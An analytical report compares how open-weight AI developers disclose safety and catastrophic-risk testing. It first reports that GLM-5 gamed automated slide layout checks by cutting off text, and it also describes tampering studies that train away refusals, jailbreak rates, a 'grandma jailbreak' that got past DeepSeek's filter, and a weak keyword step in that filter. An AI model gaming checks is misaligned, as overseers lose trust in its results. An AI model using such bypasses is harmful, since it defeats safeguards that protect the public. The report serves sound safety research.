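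Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. On loss of control, it found the model "materially below frontier capabilities". It said its internal test results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

Reflection AI later provided figures for that comparison by including Inkling among its twelve comparison models. Inkling came second in virology with 55.5%, succeeded in every completed attempt at the DNA fragment task, and was among the ten models that declined at most 35.9% of high-risk biological requests. The two companies compete, so outside replication would be useful. But if the figures are right, a model can be "in line with other open-weight models" and still be fairly permissive and knowledgeable.

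Inkling gets level 2 rather than level 3 because Thinking Machines sets no capability threshold. Its stated policy is to widen access in stages, for example through monitored access or hosted fine-tuning, and at each stage to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The company could hold a model back under this policy, but it doesn't define in advance what evidence would lead it to do so. It published the policy 16 days after releasing Inkling's weights.

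### Comparing a model with what is already available

Both labs used a marginal-risk test, asking whether their model would add to the danger from models that people can already download. Mistral makes the same argument about Large 4's cyber skills, but these two labs also applied it to biology. If Kimi K3 has more biology knowledge than Beam and refuses less often, withholding Beam does little to stop an attacker.

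This standard shifts with each release. Suppose that every new open model scores two points higher on a virology test than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet after ten releases the score has risen by twenty points without any developer breaching the standard. A fixed threshold, such as the cyber example in METR's template, would catch this cumulative increase.

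Under this test, a developer's caution also depends on how cautious other developers are. Eight of the twelve models that Reflection AI compared with Beam are Chinese, including the highest scorers on most of the biology tests. Chinese releases therefore largely determine how much risk this American lab considers acceptable.

### Cohere, Ai2 and LG

Thinking Machines shows that a lab can report on catastrophic risk without a framework. It isn't among the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and its essay on safe release lacks the thresholds that a framework needs. Reflection AI isn't listed either, but the list is older than Beam.

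Cohere could be the reverse case, with a framework but little reporting. METR lists Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, which came last in Stelling and colleagues' scoring. A framework that weak probably commits Cohere to little, and the company's reports on its Command models could easily cover only content harms. This is a guess based on the framework's quality, and confirming it would require coding the Command reports.

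Neither Ai2 nor LG AI Research is on METR's list. Ai2 would be an especially informative case because it publishes its training data and code along with its weights. If its safety reporting were sparse, a general reluctance to publish couldn't be the reason, though it might be at Mistral.

### Reasons a small lab could give for saying less

Low capability is the obvious excuse for sparse catastrophic-risk reporting. Thinking Machines wrote in its launch post, *Inkling* (2026), that the model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that Inkling led American open-weight models at launch, scoring 41 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but trailed the best Chinese ones.

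Beam also trails other open models in coding. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that it scored 80.1 on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, close to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (81.0) but well behind Kimi K3 (88.3) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (90.6). On DeepSWE, another coding test, Beam scored 44.4, almost 30 points behind DeepSeek's model.

Thinking Machines used the modest ranking of its model, Beam, to decide which questions to investigate, but still tested it. That was right, because general ability is a poor guide to dangerous knowledge. Beam scored clearly below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 on coding but slightly above both on the test about dangerous pathogens. A developer that skips biological testing because its model is behind the leaders could therefore fail to notice that the model has caught up in that area.

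A small staff could also explain sparse reporting. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* puts Thinking Machines at roughly 200 people. The company brought in outside testers to make up for this, and Reflection AI did much the same. Testing is also unlikely to be too expensive for a lab that trains large models. Reflection AI ran about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks in one stage of Beam's training, and a five-hour trial with twenty people must cost very little by comparison.

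A lab can also leave safety to whoever deploys the model. In its card for Inkling, NVIDIA asks deployers to add content filters, monitoring and human oversight, and to test the model for their own use. Mistral's models come with much the same advice. But Inkling's developer also ran its own tests for catastrophic risk, so a lab can hand some responsibility to deployers and still report on those risks.

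A developer can favor openness and still report on risk in detail. In its statement of aims, Reflection AI rejects "security through obscurity" and argues that safety should come from science done in the open. Mistral's Pierre Stock makes a similar case for letting outsiders check a model. Unlike Mistral, Reflection AI published a large set of its own tests for outsiders to check.

Federal review doesn't seem to have forced these labs to test, since according to FutureSearch, the White House exempted American open-weight models from its pre-release security reviews. Investors, customers or state law may have pushed them to do it. There is also only one model family from each company to judge by, and a start-up may take more care over its first release than over later ones.

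### The count

| Developer | Model | Framework | Catastrophic risks tested | Disclosure level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Beam | Open Safety Framework | Biological, chemical, cyber, loss of control | 3 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | Not on METR's list | CBRN, cyber, loss of control | 2 |
| Cohere | Command | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Not coded | Not coded |
| Ai2 | OLMo | Not on METR's list | Not coded | Not coded |
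| LG AI Research | EXAONE | Not on METR's list | Not coded | Not coded |

Neither of the two coded labs is at level 0 or 1, but if all three uncoded developers are, the count would be three of five. Mistral's Large 4 is at level 1, so adding Mistral makes the count one of three coded developers and between one and four of all six. The baseline rate could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 67%. The two coded labs may also not be typical of small open developers elsewhere, because both are American and well funded, and both released their first models in the second half of 2026.

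## Large Western companies that release open weights under a published framework

OpenAI, Google and Meta all have a frontier safety framework and release open weights. OpenAI reported a great deal about catastrophic risk when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, including the results of tampering tests, which it compared with a threshold in its framework. Releasing open weights therefore doesn't in itself keep a developer quiet about these risks. Google's Gemma 4 barely reaches level 1, so having a framework doesn't guarantee much reporting.

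| Company | Open-weight model | Framework applied to it? | What the company published | Disclosure level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Yes | Tampering tests in biology and cybersecurity, compared with "High" | 3 |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Google says so in one sentence | Claims about content safety, without scores | 1, barely |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Meta says the model passed criteria derived from it | No results in the press coverage | Unsettled |

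### What OpenAI wanted to know about gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety testing, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel). The resulting study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), starts by criticizing the developers of earlier open models, including Google's first Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for estimating possible harm from refusal rates. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone modified it.

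OpenAI's researchers considered an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. OpenAI simulated this attacker by applying its own best training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It trained one version to stop refusing requests, and others both to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

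OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a third category, AI self-improvement. The study left it out because the model was not close to the threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. The study also didn't test for loss of control more broadly, though Reflection AI and Thinking Machines later tested their own models for it.

The relevant threshold was "High", which a model reaches in biology by giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get anyway, towards creating a known biological threat. Another OpenAI model could plausibly have reached this threshold in August 2025, because the company had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology and chemistry.

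### The biology results

Gryphon Free Response is a test made up of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it always refused, while human experts scored roughly 20%. After OpenAI trained the model further, it hardly ever refused unsafe requests and scored above the experts.

The researchers compared the biology-trained version with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests.

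| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with the Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
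| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed, using unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

Even after the extra training, the model was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. This matters because a novice in a laboratory is most likely to get stuck when troubleshooting.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, all of which Reflection AI later used on Beam. The worst-case versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this part of the study.

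These comparisons probably make gpt-oss look slightly riskier, relative to the Chinese models, than it is. OpenAI gave its own model extra training and better tools but didn't do the same for the Chinese models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get out of the Chinese models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this. They also compared the ordinary gpt-oss, without browsing, with the Chinese models as released, and at least one Chinese model scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests.

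The study also offers evidence on whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes open weights safer. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss. It then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount of that biology data, with refusals removed from both. The two performed similarly on biology. Halving that data therefore brought no obvious safety benefit, though this doesn't rule out a benefit from more thorough filtering.

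### The cybersecurity results

Extra training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The researchers used challenges from security competitions, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system. They trained the model on the easier challenges and tested it on the professional-level ones, where its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3.

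They also built five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where the model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them without hints.

Removing refusals couldn't help here, since the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on approaches that were working. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker looking for flaws in public source code might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

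The study supports OpenAI's claim that, in biology, gpt-oss adds little to what existing open-weight models can do. For cybersecurity, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, which is not an open-weight model, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true.

### How the results entered the release decision

OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was below High because the modified version performed worse on average than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. It also argued that the model might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but didn't advance them substantially. The paper reports that these findings contributed to the decision to release, but that the final judgment on risk depends on a wider internal process that also considers threat models and available safeguards.

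This is enough for level 3, although High describes an effect on novices that no test score corresponds to exactly. The conclusion therefore depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment of o3, which the modified model roughly matched on the SecureBio tests.

The first part of the argument makes OpenAI's approach sturdier than a pure marginal-risk test. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well, so that small increases from one release to the next don't add up unnoticed. They also acknowledge that their tests might have missed the model's maximum capability, because their training data was small and incomplete, their software tools were simple, and an attacker could put back the material that OpenAI had filtered out.

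Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the release by its own framework and without external oversight. The objection is fair, because although SecureBio helped with tests and METR gave feedback on the paper, neither could stop the release. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, without comparable evaluations. By then OpenAI had published biology results for earlier models from both companies, so a competitor was telling the public more about this risk than the developers were.

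OpenAI went beyond the usual closed-model tests for its open model. It reasoned that a developer cannot meaningfully intervene after releasing weights, so it placed more emphasis than before on how much the release would add to existing dangers.

### Google's one sentence on Gemma 4

Gemma 4 is a family of five open-weight models, the largest with about 31 billion parameters. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company built them and gives translation scores for individual pairs of languages, but its safety section contains no scores. That section lists five kinds of content that Google wants to prevent: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content (such as the promotion of suicide), sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. It also claims "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models and "minimal policy violations".

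In the Gemma report, Google mentions its framework in only half a sentence, writing that it is "upholding the commitments laid out in our Frontier Safety Framework". Google cites the 2024 announcement of the framework, although it had published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, three months before the Gemma report. The report names no capability level from the framework and gives no results for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

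Level 1 strictly requires scores. Gemma 4 is rated level 1 because Google described the outcome of its content-safety tests, but a strict reader could put it between 0 and 1. Mistral has no framework, but it reported slightly more than Google on this point by publishing a refusal rate for Large 4.

The omission is more puzzling because the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, states that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". Either Google ran its dangerous-capability tests on Gemma 4 and left the results out of both documents, or the claim covers only content safety and is misleading, because most readers would take it to include all of Gemini's safety evaluations. Google tested the models without external safety filters, which is sensible for open weights, but neither document mentions testing a deliberately modified copy.

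Google gives no reason for publishing so little. It could argue that its framework is for frontier models and that Gemma 4 is too small to count. That may well be right for the versions that run on phones, but it is less convincing for the largest, which scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Google also advertises "frontier-level performance at each size" in the model card. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at the same pace, so a model's size isn't a good reason to skip the tests. If the results were low, Google could easily have published them.

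### Meta's closed and open versions of Muse Spark

Meta offers a more direct comparison between closed and open models because it has released both kinds within one family. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta has published reports under it for several closed versions of Muse Spark.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concludes that the first version's chemical and biological capabilities had likely reached "high risk" before safeguards. Meta then added several layers of protection, cited the model's strong record of refusing hazardous requests, and released it to power its Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) finds the same protections adequate for a second version, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers a third version in all three risk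 areas. This is level 3 reporting, but the models are closed, so they don't count in the comparison.

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October 2026. It has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The news site Arab48 reports that Meta built it on Muse Spark 1.2, a later member of the same family. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark Open model* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because others can modify open weights, and that the company says the model passed release criteria derived from its scaling framework.

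Meta says it applied a framework to its open model. The first Muse Spark was acceptable because of its safeguards, but a downloaded model doesn't include the ones that run on Meta's servers. It does keep any extra safety training, but a skilled attacker can largely undo that, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If Muse Spark Open knows as much about biology as its closed predecessor did, it is unclear what made it safe to release.

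Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the open version, tested a modified copy and found less capability than expected, or decided that the model adds little to what people can already download. Kimi K3 beat it by 85 to 76.4 on one coding test in Meta's own results, which fits the last explanation, but Beam has shown how poorly coding scores predict biological knowledge. Any of these explanations would be important to an outside reader, and the press coverage mentions none of them. Muse Spark Open would be at level 3 if Meta published a report like the one for Muse Spark 1.1, and at level 1 if it published only refusal rates.

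Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons for keeping its best models closed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta's most advanced model, Muse Wonder, is available only through the company's own services. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had already urged caution about open-sourcing models in July 2025, as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025). But these reasons concern which models to release, and don't justify saying less about the ones Meta does release.

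Zuckerberg also has strong reasons to release models. In an August 2026 essay, he argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and presented Meta's open models as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). At the same time, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, five days after launching it as a closed model, as Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes. That public promise may make it harder for Meta to withhold the weights two months later. But Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releases, and Mistral has no known equivalent.

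### When the best models stay closed

Google and Meta could both exclude open models from a framework by defining its scope narrowly. Meta's earlier *Frontier AI Framework* covered only frontier models, in line with the Seoul commitments. A company that keeps its strongest models closed can publish and follow a strict framework without the framework requiring it to report on any model that people can download.

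Meta's reliance on safeguards for the first Muse Spark suggests that an open model isn't always safer than a stronger closed one, and that being weaker is therefore not enough reason to skip tests. OpenAI could have given that reason for gpt-oss, which was weaker than o3, but it ran the tests anyway.

Nvidia and Microsoft also have frameworks and release open weights. The comparison does not code Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, Microsoft's Phi or IBM's Granite. If all three are at level 1, OpenAI's gpt-oss result is an exception among large companies and Google's is typical.

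### How much staff, money and legal exposure explain

OpenAI published a model's weights and still reported at level 3, and Reflection AI later did the same with far fewer resources. Releasing open weights therefore doesn't justify a developer's silence about catastrophic risk.

It may still be right about resources. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had its own advanced training software, data from earlier projects and an outside biosecurity partner. It also recruited 12 biologists with doctorates as a human baseline for one test. Mistral and Moonshot would struggle to match all of this, but they could manage a smaller version, as Thinking Machines did. Alibaba is large enough to do all of it.

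Large American companies also have more to lose in court and from regulators. Under EU law the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, TechCentral.ie reports, which would be far more for Meta than for Mistral. New US state laws add to the pressure. EU law also exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so developers of models that don't pose such risk have less reason to write much.

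But Google has at least as much money and legal exposure as OpenAI, and it published far less about Gemma 4 than OpenAI did about gpt-oss. Those advantages make thorough reporting easier but don't ensure it. Having a framework doesn't ensure it either. Google has one and is at level 1, the same as Mistral's Large 4, while Thinking Machines reached level 2 without appearing on METR's list. A company's decision about a particular release seems to matter more than its resources or its framework, so it is risky to infer a developer's reporting from its country, size or published policies.

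## DeepSeek's safety documentation

DeepSeek's safety reporting also varies from release to release. The company has published one detailed set of safety results, for its reasoning model R1. These results appeared in September 2025, eight months after the model, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The technical report for V4, a much larger model from 2026, seems to contain no comparable results.

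| Document | Date | Safety content | Disclosure level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First R1 paper | January 2025 | No known test results | 0, provisional |
| R1 paper in *Nature*, with supplement | September 2025 | Refusal and content-safety scores, including jailbreak tests | 1 |
| V4 technical report | 2026 | No safety heading in the contents list | 0, provisional |
| V4.1 documents | 2026 | Not coded | Not coded |

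The first R1 paper gets level 0 because Meinhardt and colleagues found safety testing only in the later, peer-reviewed version. This fits the timeline, since DeepSeek copied many of the scores in its safety report from HELM, an independent leaderboard hosted at Stanford, in April 2025, after the first paper came out. People had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by the time the *Nature* paper was published, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so the results came too late to help anyone outside the company judge whether releasing the weights was wise.

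The *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), contains a short safety statement and gives the results in a supplement. DeepSeek also added the roughly ten-page safety report to a revised version of its preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### The filter around R1

DeepSeek reports many of its results both with and without what it calls a risk control system, a filter on the company's own service. The filter first checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with eleven safety standards. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them, and the system then determines whether to retract the exchange.

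One of the standards forbids help with hacking or with making weapons and controlled biochemicals. Others forbid vulgar language, predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes, and advice on getting around network restrictions. DeepSeek published the full instructions it gives V3 and recommends that anyone who builds a service on R1 set up a similar system. The keyword step looks like a weak point, because a dangerous question that contains none of the listed words never reaches V3.

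Someone who downloads R1 to cause harm won't install the filter, just as they wouldn't install Mistral's Shieldstral. The scores without the filter are therefore the relevant ones for open weights.

### Scores on ordinary requests

DeepSeek compared R1 with other models on six public benchmarks. Four consist mostly of requests that a model should decline or handle carefully, on subjects such as scams, violence and self-harm. A fifth also checks whether a model refuses harmless questions, and the sixth tests for social bias.

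The company also wrote its own test, which divided content-safety problems into four categories (discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical issues) with 28 subcategories. It wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each subcategory and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek compared a sample of these labels with human judgments, and they agreed more than 95% of the time.

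| Model | Average on six public benchmarks (higher is safer) | HarmBench alone (higher is safer) | Unsafe answers, DeepSeek's own test | Unsafe answers, same test with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 85.9% | 35.0% | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with filter | 95.0% | 89.3% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 91.5% | 67.0% | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 96.3% | 96.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
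| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 95.3% | 83.0% | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 92.2% | 72.7% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 93.6% | 84.0% | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 94.6% | 83.3% | 10.7% | 26.2% |

DeepSeek reports R1's scores with and without the filter only for HarmBench. It gives a single score for each of the other five public benchmarks, so HarmBench accounts for all of the filter's effect on R1's average. Without the filter, R1 scored 35% on HarmBench. DeepSeek attributes this low score to copyright questions, because R1 doesn't refuse to write out song lyrics. Copyright could explain the whole shortfall only if about two thirds of the questions concerned it, but DeepSeek lists it as just one of four areas the benchmark covers.

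R1's written reasoning accounts for some of the failures. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning, R1's score without the filter rose from 35% to 58%. People who run the weights themselves can read the reasoning, so hiding it protects only users of a hosted service.

DeepSeek claims that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal requests. This is true when the filter is on, with 6.6% of its answers in that category unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9% were unsafe, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

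DeepSeek then translated its test into 50 languages and scored the answers, giving full marks for a safe answer and slightly fewer for a refusal. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even without the filter, R1 scored at least 60% in every language.

### The jailbreak results

DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get a model to drop its refusals, and attached them at random to questions from its own test. Without the filter, the jailbreaks raised R1's share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9%.

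This isn't quite a fair comparison with the closed models, because their scores include whatever filters OpenAI and Anthropic run. But the missing filter doesn't fully explain R1's result. DeepSeek describes Qwen as having the same disadvantage, and Qwen gave unsafe answers only 29.7% of the time. DeepSeek's own V3, which has the same base model as R1, gave them 36.4% of the time without a filter.

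R1's extra training in reasoning may have weakened its refusals. DeepSeek trained R1 for safety using a reward model built from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. But it used such learned rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps in the last stage of training, because it had found that models learn to exploit flaws in these rewards. Those 400 steps may have been too few to make R1's refusals withstand attacks.

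With the filter on, only 4.3% of the answers to jailbreak prompts were unsafe, mostly because the service refused 87.3% of the prompts.

In the main text, Guo and colleagues describe the safety of the model itself as moderate and comparable with GPT-4o's. This is about right for plain questions, but under jailbreaks, R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The paper reports this result only in the supplement.

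Still, DeepSeek published the number, which gives readers a clear warning about using R1 without protection. Mistral published a single flattering average for Large 4, and Google gave no safety scores for Gemma 4. The R1 report is the most informative of the three on content safety.

The results with the filter probably overstate the safety of DeepSeek's service. The China Media Project, a research group, tried jailbreaking R1 in English on DeepSeek's own website, where the filter was presumably running. It reports getting instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax, cyanide and several explosives, and suggests that this took about five minutes. One method was the "grandma jailbreak", an old trick that presents the request as a grandmother's bedtime story. The same kind of trick worked on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

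The group doesn't give the number of attempts, so its test gives no failure rate to compare with DeepSeek's 4.3%. The two results are still compatible. If every attempt had an independent 4.3% chance of working, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Real attackers also change their approach when one fails. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, published on a Springer Nature community site, calls the paper's safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that all of it is static testing. That description is fair, since the method combines fixed questions with fixed jailbreaks.

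### Willingness without ability

All of these tests measure R1's willingness to help, not its ability. The China Media Project calls the instructions it obtained accurate, but doesn't explain how it checked them.

In their safety statement for DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues warn that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more feasible to carry out. A developer could test this claim about dangerous capability by having experts grade plans from R1 and from a model without the reasoning training, but the paper reports no such test.

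DeepSeek also warns that further training could remove an open-weight model's safety protections. OpenAI had the same concern about gpt-oss and tested it by training the model further, but DeepSeek reports no such test.

The safety report also does not measure CBRN capability, skill at cyberattacks or autonomous behaviour. DeepSeek's own test includes terrorism and cybercrime, but only as requests the model should handle safely. The *Nature* paper therefore stays at level 1, despite having far more safety material than most documents at that level.

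### What others measured

Outsiders had already published some of the missing information when the *Nature* paper came out in September 2025. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published a month earlier, included biology results for R1-0528, a later version of R1.

Reflection AI later tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored almost as high as Beam on dangerous pathogens, putting it well above the expert reference. DeepSeek could have written a level 2 report just by publishing a score like that and discussing what it meant for an attacker.

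These tests would not have required much extra work. DeepSeek had already written more than a thousand safety questions, translated them into 50 languages and run several competitors' models on them. Running R1 on a few hundred virology questions is a similar task. Getting access to the tests may have been harder, because some of the best biology tests are private and an American organisation might hesitate to share them with a Chinese company. DeepSeek could still have hired biologists to write its own questions, or used public ones.

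DeepSeek may even have the results, if the South China Morning Post's source was right about its internal testing. In that case, the company decided not to publish them. The R1 report shows how much it could write about safety when it chose to.

### V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek estimates that the larger model is roughly three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. That makes it a better candidate for dangerous-capability tests than R1 was.

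The report runs to more than 50 pages and is as open about engineering as DeepSeek's earlier work. It explains how the company reduced the computation the model's attention mechanism needs on long texts, kept training stable, and trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding before merging them into one model. It has sections on Chinese writing, search, office work and coding agents. No heading in the main text or appendices mentions safety.

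Level 0 is provisional because a refusal score could still appear under another heading. Even so, DeepSeek published a safety report with its own appendix for one flagship model and apparently did not for the next. The V3 updates released between R1 and V4 aren't coded, so it is unclear when this reporting stopped, and it may have resumed with V4.1.

DeepSeek also advertises V4 capabilities that matter for risk. In its internal evaluation of agent tasks, the larger V4 model outperformed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5. DeepSeek presents this result as a reason to use the model, much as Mistral did with its cyber scores, so it doesn't count towards level 2.

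### Did the referees ask for it?

The best evidence that peer review produced the R1 safety material is an article by *Nature* reporter Elizabeth Gibney, republished in Scientific American. She writes that DeepSeek added clarifications on several matters, including the model's safety, in response to the referees' comments. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told her that without public sharing of this kind it is very hard to tell whether such models pose risks.

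The referees raised safety, and at least one of them cared about risk. But Gibney's account doesn't show that they asked for benchmarks, jailbreak tests or a report of this length. DeepSeek may have already planned some of the safety material, or may have gone well beyond what the referees wanted.

The rise and fall could have other explanations. The *Nature* paper came out eight months after R1, which gave DeepSeek time to run tests it may not have had time for before the launch. R1 had also become famous by then, and famous models attract safety questions even when no journal is involved. V4 is officially a preview, and a safety report could follow. With only one peer-reviewed model, nobody can separate these explanations.

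Peer review best fits the pattern in DeepSeek's safety reporting. DeepSeek published no known safety results when it first released R1, published a full report when it had to satisfy referees, and apparently published none when it released V4 without peer review. China's content rules applied throughout, so they don't explain the change. DeepSeek was probably silent in January 2025 partly because nobody with power over the paper had asked for safety results.

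The referees' demand also seems to have shaped DeepSeek's answer. They asked about the model's safety in general, which refusal rates can answer, and DeepSeek reported refusal rates. Had a referee asked how much R1 would help someone trying to make a pathogen, or what happens when someone trains the refusals away, DeepSeek would have had to run a different kind of test or explain why it hadn't. No referees reviewed Mistral's release of Large 4, and the company still reached the same level as DeepSeek did in *Nature*, though with a single refusal rate instead of ten pages.

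## Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot

Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot work under the same national rules as DeepSeek, but they treat safety differently. Z.ai has changed the most. It published a content-safety score for GLM-4.5 and apparently nothing on safety for GLM-5. In August 2026 it held back the weights of GLM-5.3, citing the danger of misuse, and in November it co-wrote a risk framework for open-weight models. Moonshot red-teamed Kimi K2, attacking its own model to find failures. A year later it released the weights of K3 four days after British and American government testers had published worrying findings about the model. Alibaba has released a separate safety classifier.

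| Developer | Model | Date | Safety content | Disclosure level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | Score on a multiple-choice safety test | 1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | February 2026 | None in the report's main text | 0, provisional |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Cyber scores, and a delay attributed to misuse risk | 1 or 2, unsettled |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Red-teaming section | 1, provisional |
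| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not coded | Not coded |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | May 2025 | Not coded | Not coded |

### From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5

Z.ai tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English on ethics, bias, illegal activities, offensiveness, mental health, physical health, and privacy and property. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports an overall score of 89.87, between GPT-4.1 (89.71) and Kimi K2 (90.48). The model scored highest on physical health (96.67), and Z.ai acknowledged that its handling of bias still needed work.

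A multiple-choice test is weaker evidence than a refusal rate, because the model only has to recognise the safest of several answers, and a real request for help with a nerve agent wouldn't include a list of options. The three models also scored within a point of each other, so the test barely separates them. GLM-4.5 falls at the weak end of level 1.

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.5. Its technical report, *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2026), describes the engineering in detail, including how Z.ai trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) and adapted it to seven Chinese chip platforms. It even reports that the share of the model's presentation slides in the correct 16:9 format rose from 40% to 92%. The main text contains no safety evaluation, not even a new SafetyBench score. Z.ai names three goals for the general stage of reinforcement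 learning (correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks), and avoiding harm isn't one of them. The Level 0 rating is provisional because an appendix could contain a score.

DeepSeek's safety reporting dropped in the same way between the *Nature* version of its R1 paper and V4. Peer review is a good explanation for DeepSeek's one-time increase in safety reporting, but Z.ai published its SafetyBench score in an ordinary technical report. Some Chinese companies evidently report a little on content safety without a reviewer asking them to, then leave it out of later reports.

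Z.ai does describe one kind of misbehaviour, which researchers call reward hacking. While GLM-5 was learning to make slides, it found ways to satisfy the automatic layout checks without making better slides, such as cutting off text that didn't fit. Z.ai closed the loopholes and treated the episode as an engineering problem, which is reasonable for slides. A loss-of-control evaluation would test whether the model also exploits loopholes in its instructions when it has access to something more important.

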